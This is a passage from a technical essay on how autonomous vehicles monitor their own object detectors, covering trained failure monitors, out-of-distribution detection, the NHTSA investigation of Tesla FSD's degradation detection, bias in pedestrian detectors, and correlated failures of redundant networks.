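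A place can also have a long record that doesn't reflect present conditions. Suppose the detector has succeeded 50 times out of 50 at a crossing, always in sunshine. In the first fog, lookup by location gives a probability of failure of 0.6⁵¹, which is practically zero. Lookup by appearance should find no matching observations, so the probability would return to 0.60. Gurău and colleagues assume that the same place leads to similar results only under similar driving conditions, and their eight drives can't cover every kind of weather and light.

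### A monitor tested on unfamiliar roads

A trained monitor has no empty entries to check, so engineers have to test how well it works on new roads. In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained the detector on one driving dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested both on a third. The study is dated, since its detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, are from 2015 and 2017. But its design is more demanding than the LFA and TRIM experiments, which trained and tested each monitor within one dataset.

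Changing the dataset clearly affected the detectors. Faster R-CNN trained on KITTI had an mAP of 66.0% on KITTI, 44.8% on BDD and 44.0% on Waymo. The mAP of RetinaNet trained on BDD fell from 65.5% on BDD to 43.9% on KITTI.

The monitor estimates mAP over a sliding window of ten frames because a slight change of viewpoint can sharply alter the mAP of a single frame, which would cause needless alarms. It sorts each window into one of five classes, each covering a range of 0.2, so the two lowest classes cover mAP below 0.4.

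Its input comes from all the convolutional layers of the detector's backbone. For a layer with *c* channels, the monitor averages the activations *L* across channels at each position (*u*, *v*):

M(u, v) = (1/c) Σₖ Lₖ(u, v).

The resulting map shows where the network responded but not which patterns it responded to. The same researchers' per-frame monitor instead kept the channels and discarded the positions. The windowed monitor stacks the ten maps from each layer, then combines the stacks from the earliest layer to the last.

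In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Faster R-CNN and the second for RetinaNet. The fifth column shows the share of windows with an mAP below 0.4 that the monitor detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector trained on | Monitor trained on | Both tested on | Windows in the wrong class | Low-mAP windows caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | KITTI | Waymo | 34%, 28% | 88.2%, 87.5% | 0.873, 0.860 |
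| BDD | Waymo | KITTI | 18%, 26% | 92.2%, 95.3% | 0.891, 0.917 |
| KITTI | BDD | Waymo | 35%, 27% | 91.6%, 91.5% | 0.892, 0.915 |
| KITTI | Waymo | BDD | 27%, 28% | 89.7%, 88.9% | 0.929, 0.873 |

The mean absolute error was between 0.18 and 0.35 of a class. A competing monitor that used only the last layer caught 23% to 71% of the low-mAP windows at the same false-alarm rate. Another, which used the confidence, overlap and size of the detector's boxes, caught 8% to 21%.

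Some of the published figures contradict each other. For RetinaNet trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, the monitor caught 95.3% of low-mAP windows at a 5% false-alarm rate, so its false-alarm rate at 95% recall should be at most 5%, but it is listed as 10.9%. The box-based monitor it was compared with also has the same twelve scores for both detectors, with two rows swapped, which suggests a copying mistake.

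The results still suggest that signs of failure can carry over from one dataset to another, although the exact rates are doubtful. The monitor had an advantage because it learned from a detector that often failed, since that detector was already running on data unlike its own training data. All three datasets also contain ordinary road scenes, and the researchers added artificial fog, snow and rain to the training images. The study therefore tests the monitor on new roads but doesn't test it in conditions missing from the training data.

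### Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as an error

Designers could add a second monitor that raises an alarm whenever the input is unlike the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, set out in full the objection that Ferreira and colleagues repeat in their survey, that monitors should look for errors instead. For a network *f* and correct answers Ω, they define the model's scope as the inputs that the network gets right:

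D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An ideal error monitor flags every input outside this scope. An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs flags everything outside the training distribution.

Suppose a detector trained in clear weather processes 900 clear frames and 100 foggy ones, and makes an error in 45 of the clear frames and 40 of the foggy ones. An alarm that recognizes fog perfectly would flag all 100 foggy frames. It would catch 40 of the 85 errors, or 47%, and the other 60 alarms would be false because the detector made no error in those frames.

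Guérin and colleagues measured this effect with image classifiers. They tested two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images and used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, every alarm was correct, because the network can't name a class it never learned. But the median recall of errors was below 0.93, since the network also made mistakes on familiar images. Recall was lower for altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones, and for adversarial attacks, and many of those alarms flagged correct answers. These figures depend on the mix of images. If unfamiliar scenes are rarer in traffic than in the tests, a larger share of the errors will occur in familiar scenes.

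Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. In one example, doubling the brightness of the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Researchers could reasonably call the brightened images familiar or unfamiliar, but the classifier still labels each one either correctly or incorrectly.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to choose alarm thresholds, adopts the error-based definition of a good monitor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that high uncertainty and unusual internal features don't reliably show that an input is unfamiliar. An ordinary but blurred pedestrian, for example, can produce high uncertainty. The paper also argues that larger models and more data don't solve the problem.

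Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, see a use for both kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They trained a detector to find runways in synthetic landing images and combined three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned operating conditions. The second flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The third compares the detector's internal values for each reported box with those of correct detections from training.

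The table shows the share of error images that each monitor caught and the share of correct images that it rejected. Both shares were calculated from the published results. The fog was artificial and at its strongest setting.

| Monitor | Errors caught, normal test | Correct images rejected, normal test | Errors caught, fog | Correct images rejected, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
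| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 96% | 94% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 27% | 13% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the normal test, the monitors caught partly different errors, and the combination caught about half of the errors. In fog, the image monitor caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly every image, so it gave almost no information about which images the detector had misread. Using it in fog amounts to switching the detector off, which may be sensible if fog is rare and the vehicle can stop safely.

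The monitor of internal values was more selective in fog but missed 73% of the errors. It is an activation memory, so its poor result is only weak evidence about monitors trained on labelled failures. Dario and colleagues conclude that all three reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check of internal values. Its monitor would reject a prediction when the features the model normally relies on are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. It would not test whether the image itself is unusual.

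### When records and monitors go out of date

Some changes, such as fog, pass quickly, while others last. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that later has to detect people in winter clothes. Removing noise from the image or switching to a backup sensor doesn't help, because the image is clear and the change is in what people are wearing.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, warns that lasting shifts in the data significantly reduce accuracy and will probably require full retraining. To notice such a shift, operators have to track the inputs, the outputs and the performance of both the model and its monitor over time. Without a reference sensor or later labelling, they can't tell whether the monitor still works.

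A long record can make the vehicle slow to respond to a change. Suppose the detector has succeeded in 80 of 100 observations on a street, then roadworks begin and its success rate drops to 30%. With a uniform prior, τ = 0.6 and equal costs, the vehicle needs about 66 more observations before it denies autonomy there. If the operator halves the weight of the old observations when the roadworks start, the vehicle needs only about 33. Gradually discounting all old observations would help with unannounced changes, but it would weaken the evidence for streets where nothing has changed. A trained monitor that uses the current frame could respond to the roadworks at once, provided they cause failures like those in its training data.

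Detector updates affect the approaches differently. Guérin and colleagues point out that changing a network's design or weights probably changes its scope, and therefore its ideal monitor. With confidence scores, only the threshold can become outdated, because the new detector produces its own scores. Errors in a monitor that uses the detector's activations may be harder to notice. After retraining, a channel that used to respond to wheels might respond to shadows, but the monitor would still output a probability between 0 and 1.

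Engineers can prevent this by storing the detector's version number with each monitor and record, and using only those that match the current detector. Roadworks are harder to catch than a software update because streets have no version number to check.

### A shuttle route and the open road

The need for past experience of a place matters much less for a shuttle on a fixed route than for a car sold for open roads. A shuttle that runs a 5 km loop 20 times a day passes every point 600 times in a month. If it carries a sensor that can check the detector, the operator can quickly build a record at busy places and rebuild it after each update. Denying autonomy at an unknown place is also the right response, because the shuttle is not meant to leave its route.

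The operator can also train a monitor on labelled failures from the same streets, so that the training data matches the conditions of use. The shuttle still needs a monitor that uses current sensor data, because records of past trips can't show that snow has just covered a camera. The operator can suspend the service in weather it has no data for.

A private car may visit a particular street once a year or never. Its manufacturer could pool observations from many cars, but only if those cars can check their own detectors and run comparable software. On a first trip to another town, a car that relied on records of past drives would either deny autonomy almost everywhere or offer it based only on its prior. A private car's main monitor therefore has to work from live data and cope with places and conditions that its designers didn't sample. Records could add early warnings on the car's regular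 routes.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A US investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which requires driver supervision, shows how hard it can be to establish whether a car on open roads detects its own degradation. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system as part of the change. This system is a form of introspection because it is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

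The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes the problem broadly, as a failure of engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), which NHTSA sent to Tesla that November, focuses on reduced visibility from "relatively common traffic occurrences", so the investigation concerns conditions that could have been foreseen.

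On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before a potential recall. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the problem more narrowly, as the degradation detection system failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA estimates that the new analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

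The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter concerns FSD's "potential failure" to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond. It contains no finding that the vehicles are defective.

Electrek reported in March that the regulator had begun with four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The count had since grown to nine incidents, with six more under review. Electrek counts one injury among the nine, while Just Auto counts two crashes with injuries. These incidents aren't enough to calculate the system's recall, because investigators selected them for their outcome and the published figures don't include the times the system warned the driver in time.

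Tesla updated its degradation detection after the pedestrian's death. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, an analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have helped only if the driver had time to act on it.

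## Whether each approach inherits the detector's biases

A monitor adds little safety if it fails in the same scenes as its detector. Suppose the detector misses a child who steps out between parked cars near a school at dusk. If the detector misses children more often than adults, it is biased, meaning that it errs more often with some people, places or conditions than with others.

The monitor can go wrong here in several ways. The detector may be systematically overconfident, for example labelling the child a bollard with a confidence of 0.95. A monitor that uses the detector's activations can share its blind spot if those activations barely respond to small figures in poor light. Label errors can mislead the monitor if annotators overlooked children in dark images. The training data may also contain few children, or the performance record may contain no drives at the end of the school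 day. Averages can hide the problem, because a monitor may catch 80% of all errors but far fewer of the missed children.

### What fairness tests of detectors found

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They labelled 20,115 people by age and 16,070 by gender, and used existing skin-tone labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K. The table shows the average share of people the detectors missed.

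| Group | Overall | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed significantly more children than adults. The gap between men and women was significant only at night, and the average gap by skin tone was not significant in either condition.

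The overall miss rate barely reflects the age gap, because only 591 of the people labelled by age were children. If the detectors had found children as reliably as adults, the overall rate would have been only 0.6 percentage points lower.

A more accurate detector can have a larger gap between its miss rates for children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults, a fivefold difference. CSP, a detector designed for pedestrians, missed 50.4% of children and 37.7% of adults, which is a smaller gap but far worse performance for both groups.

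Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in the image. They base this on the fact that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, but this doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of having few children in the training data. The study also covered only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, so it would have excluded the child between the parked cars. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), a paper on a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes that the usual datasets have no age labels and often under-represent children.

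The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found a significant gap in three of the eight detectors, all of which missed people with lighter skin more often. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested the detector DETR on FACET, a set of photographs with skin-tone labels. DETR did best on the lightest skin and worst on the darkest, no matter how much the researchers darkened the images. The studies used different images and detectors, and artificial darkening doesn't reproduce headlights or camera noise.

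A larger study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), examined posture by testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight, closed legs than for people with bent or open legs. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind, which matters because someone crossing the road usually appears side-on. A parked car hides the lower body first, and hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

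The posture gaps hardly changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues kept only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so small size doesn't explain them.

### Confidence scores for under-represented people

A detector can appear well calibrated overall but be overconfident about some people. Suppose that, of the boxes with a confidence of 0.7, 95% surround tall figures and 5% surround short ones. If 71% of the boxes around tall figures are correct but only 50% of those around short figures are, about 70% of all the boxes are correct. The score matches the overall accuracy but is 20 percentage points too high for short figures.

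A confidence threshold can widen such gaps. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90 of 100 adults and 60 of 100 children. The threshold withholds 10 correct and 8 wrong answers about adults, but 30 correct and 10 wrong answers about children. Accuracy on the remaining answers rises from 90% to 98% for adults and falls from 60% to 50% for children. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 77%, so the threshold looks like an improvement.

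*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text and found this pattern. On one text dataset, withholding the least confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On photographs of faces, the worst-off group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results. Training the model to be equally accurate for all groups largely solved the problem, but it required group labels in the training data. None of the datasets involved driving.

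*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can disadvantage them further. In driving, though, a low confidence score for a child could be useful if it makes the vehicle slow down. The dangerous cases are confident mistakes and people for whom the detector draws no bounding box.

In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test, the detector YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of the pedestrians with no confidence cut-off and 27.5% with a cut-off of 0.5, so about four-fifths of the people missed at 0.5 had a suitable box with a lower score. The cut-off also increased the disadvantage for people with straight, closed legs from 4.6 to 14.8 points. A monitor that uses the discarded boxes could therefore recover some of the people whom the cut-off treats unfairly, but it would also raise more false alarms.

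### What a trained monitor learns about missed children

Training a monitor on the detector's failures partly corrects for uneven coverage. Children made up 2.9% of the people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age, but about 13% of those whom Faster R-CNN missed. Children would therefore make up a larger share of the people in the monitor's training data than in the detector's, though most would still be adults. If the monitor caught 83% of missed adults and 60% of missed children, its overall recall would be 80%, and the gap between the two groups would not be visible from that figure alone.

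Label errors can undo this advantage. If the detector and the annotator both miss a child at dusk, the frame counts as error-free, and the monitor learns not to raise an alarm in similar scenes. This is more dangerous than the false alarms that missing labels cause during testing, because the test labels may also omit children at dusk and so hide the mistake.

Averaging over classes in mAP can hide a missed pedestrian, and merging classes can hide other errors. Keser and Knoll put pedestrians, cyclists and riders into one class called People, so mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian isn't an error in their labels. Their results also can't show whether LFA detects missed cyclists as well as missed pedestrians.

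An introspection network that takes the raw image as input does not use the detector's activations, but it may still share the detector's blind spots. For example, if both networks were trained on the same streets and children rarely appeared there, both will have had few examples of children to learn from.

### Records of familiar streets

A performance record stores actual results, so an overconfident detector can't make a place look safe by giving high scores. But the record averages over everyone who was there. With the daytime miss rates above and the same share of children, it would eventually show a success rate of about 81%. If the designers require 60%, the vehicle would offer autonomy even though the detector finds only 59% of children. The record would be least representative when school ends and more children are on the street.

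Labels from another sensor inherit that sensor's weaknesses. In the Milton Keynes experiment, the laser scanner avoided the camera's problems in poor light but missed some people. Suppose 80 adults and 20 children pass a crossing, and the camera detector finds 72 of the adults and 10 of the children, a true success rate of 82%. If the laser finds every adult but only 10 children, its labels omit the other 10 children.

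If the laser and the camera find the same 10 children, the record gains 82 successes and only 8 failures, because neither sensor detects the other 10. The recorded success rate is 91% overall and 100% for children, so mistakes that the two sensors share make the place look safe. If the laser instead finds the 10 children that the camera missed, those children count as failures and the camera's 10 correct detections count as phantoms. The rate drops to 72%, so mistakes that the sensors don't share make the vehicle too cautious.

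Records also suffer from selection bias, because they describe only the places and times at which vehicles have driven. An operator can make this worse by acting on them. With a uniform prior and a required success rate of 0.6, a single failure at a new place gives

P(θ ≤ 0.6) = 1 − 0.4² = 0.84,

so the vehicle denies autonomy. If the operator then sends vehicles along other streets, the record never changes. Even where the detector succeeds 90% of the time, one street in ten would start with a failure and stay closed. A bad street that starts with a success stays open, so later failures can correct the record. The operator could avoid this trap by continuing to send cars with human drivers to the rejected streets.

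### How inconsistency checks work

In their survey, Yatbaz and colleagues describe only inconsistency checks as robust to bias. They reason that one source's bias shows up as a disagreement with another source that doesn't share it, which the monitor can detect without ground truth.

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used two such checks in *Failing to Learn* to find cars that a detector had missed. The first compares the detector's boxes with those of a tracker, which predicts where objects from earlier frames should be now. If no current box overlaps the predicted one with an IoU of at least 0.5, the system records a possible miss. The second check uses the offset between the left and right camera images to shift each box from the right image into the left one, then looks for a matching detection there.

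Some disagreements occur because the tracker has drifted or something blocks one camera's view, not because the detector missed an object. A classifier therefore judges each disagreement by the size and position of the possible miss, its confidence and any overlapping boxes. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, treating every disagreement as an error gave an average precision of 0.71 with the tracker and 0.54 with the two cameras. The classifier raised these to 0.92 and 0.82, although it was trained only on synthetic images.

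These scores measure only how well the system sorts disagreements. A car that the detector misses in both cameras' images creates no disagreement, so it doesn't lower the score. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for the tracker, which can't help if the detector never finds the object. A car pulling out of a driveway may cause a collision before the detector finds it.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many checks in a diagnostic graph. The graph links a perception system's parts and their outputs to tests of whether those outputs are plausible and agree with each other. One algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. Others calculate the probability of each fault or use a neural network trained on such graphs. In a driving simulator, the monitors typically ran in under 5 ms and gave enough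 warning to stop the vehicle in realistic scenarios.

Suppose a camera, a LiDAR and a radar each report the objects ahead, and the monitor compares every pair. If only the camera misses a child, both comparisons with the camera fail and the third passes. The explanation with the fewest faults is that the camera failed, which is correct. But if the LiDAR and radar miss the child and the camera detects her, the results are the same, and the algorithm wrongly identifies the camera as faulty. The alarm is still useful if any disagreement makes the vehicle slow down, but it is dangerous if the vehicle then ignores the camera. Antonante and colleagues prove limits on how many simultaneous faults can be identified from a graph of such comparisons, and these limits depend on how much redundancy the system has.

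If all three sensors miss a child, every check passes. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their survey that these checks fail when all the methods fail, so their claim that the checks are robust holds only for biases that the sources don't share.

### How often separate networks fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested this assumption in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, published in the 2022 volume *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben. They asked whether redundant networks could make safety testing feasible. In their most favourable scenario, direct testing needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two subsystems with independent errors would reduce this to 52 million, but an error correlation of just 0.01 would raise that to 36.9 billion.

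They then measured the correlation between pairs of networks that classify small images. Some pairs had the same design and training data. Others had separate training data, different designs and different methods for setting the starting weights. In a further test, five networks each viewed digits in 3D from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors. If each network has error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of one network's errors that the other also gets wrong is

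shared errors = p + ρ(1 − p).

The last two columns below come from this formula and the published average accuracies.

| Task | Difference between the networks | Correlation | Errors shared | Errors shared if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Starting weights only | 0.71 | 74% | 9% |
| Handwritten letters | Data, design and starting method | 0.58 | 62% | 10% |
| Photographs in ten classes | Starting weights only | 0.73 | 80% | 28% |
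| Photographs in ten classes | Data, design and starting method | 0.65 | 77% | 34% |
| Digits in 3D | Viewing angle | 0.24 | 43% | 25% |

Changing the design or the starting method made almost no difference, so the lower correlations for letters and photographs came from separating the training data. Separating the data also made each network less accurate. For letters, the share of images that both networks got wrong stayed at about 6.5%.

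The networks' errors were most strongly correlated where the networks were most certain. For the one-eighth of letters with the lowest combined entropy, the correlation was 1.0, even between networks trained on separate data. Mislabeled letters could contribute, because two networks that both identify such a letter correctly would both be counted as wrong. Where the labels are correct, neither a confidence threshold nor a comparison of the two networks' answers would catch these errors.

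Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to make different mistakes. A mild version of this training lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pairs' combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A stronger version lowered the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

The researchers call these results preliminary, and small images of digits are very different from traffic scenes. Comparing two classifiers can reveal an error when they are wrong in different ways, but two detectors that miss the same child both report nothing, so comparing them won't reveal the miss. The lower correlation between viewing angles suggests that comparing different sensors is better than comparing two networks on one camera, but a real camera and LiDAR may share more or fewer errors than the classifiers did on these digits.

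### Testing the monitors themselves

No published study appears to report a driving monitor's recall separately by the age or skin tone of the people the detector missed. There is a little evidence on lighting. Vogt and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout by day and by night and found that its uncertainty tracked errors at least as well at night. Keser and Knoll report scores only for whole datasets. BDD100K already records the time of day, so comparing LFA by day and by night would need no new labels.

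Testing by age is harder. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), which looks for groups that pedestrian detectors handle badly, leaves out small figures because neither people nor an automatic labeller can reliably judge their age or gender. Li and colleagues have published their labels, but these include only 190 children in BDD100K. If a detector missed a quarter of them, the monitor's recall for children would be measured on about 48 cases, and a measured recall of 80% could mean a true recall anywhere from roughly 69% to 91%. A monitor that judges whole frames would have even fewer usable cases, because an alarm can be clearly attributed to a missed child only if the detector missed nothing else in that frame.
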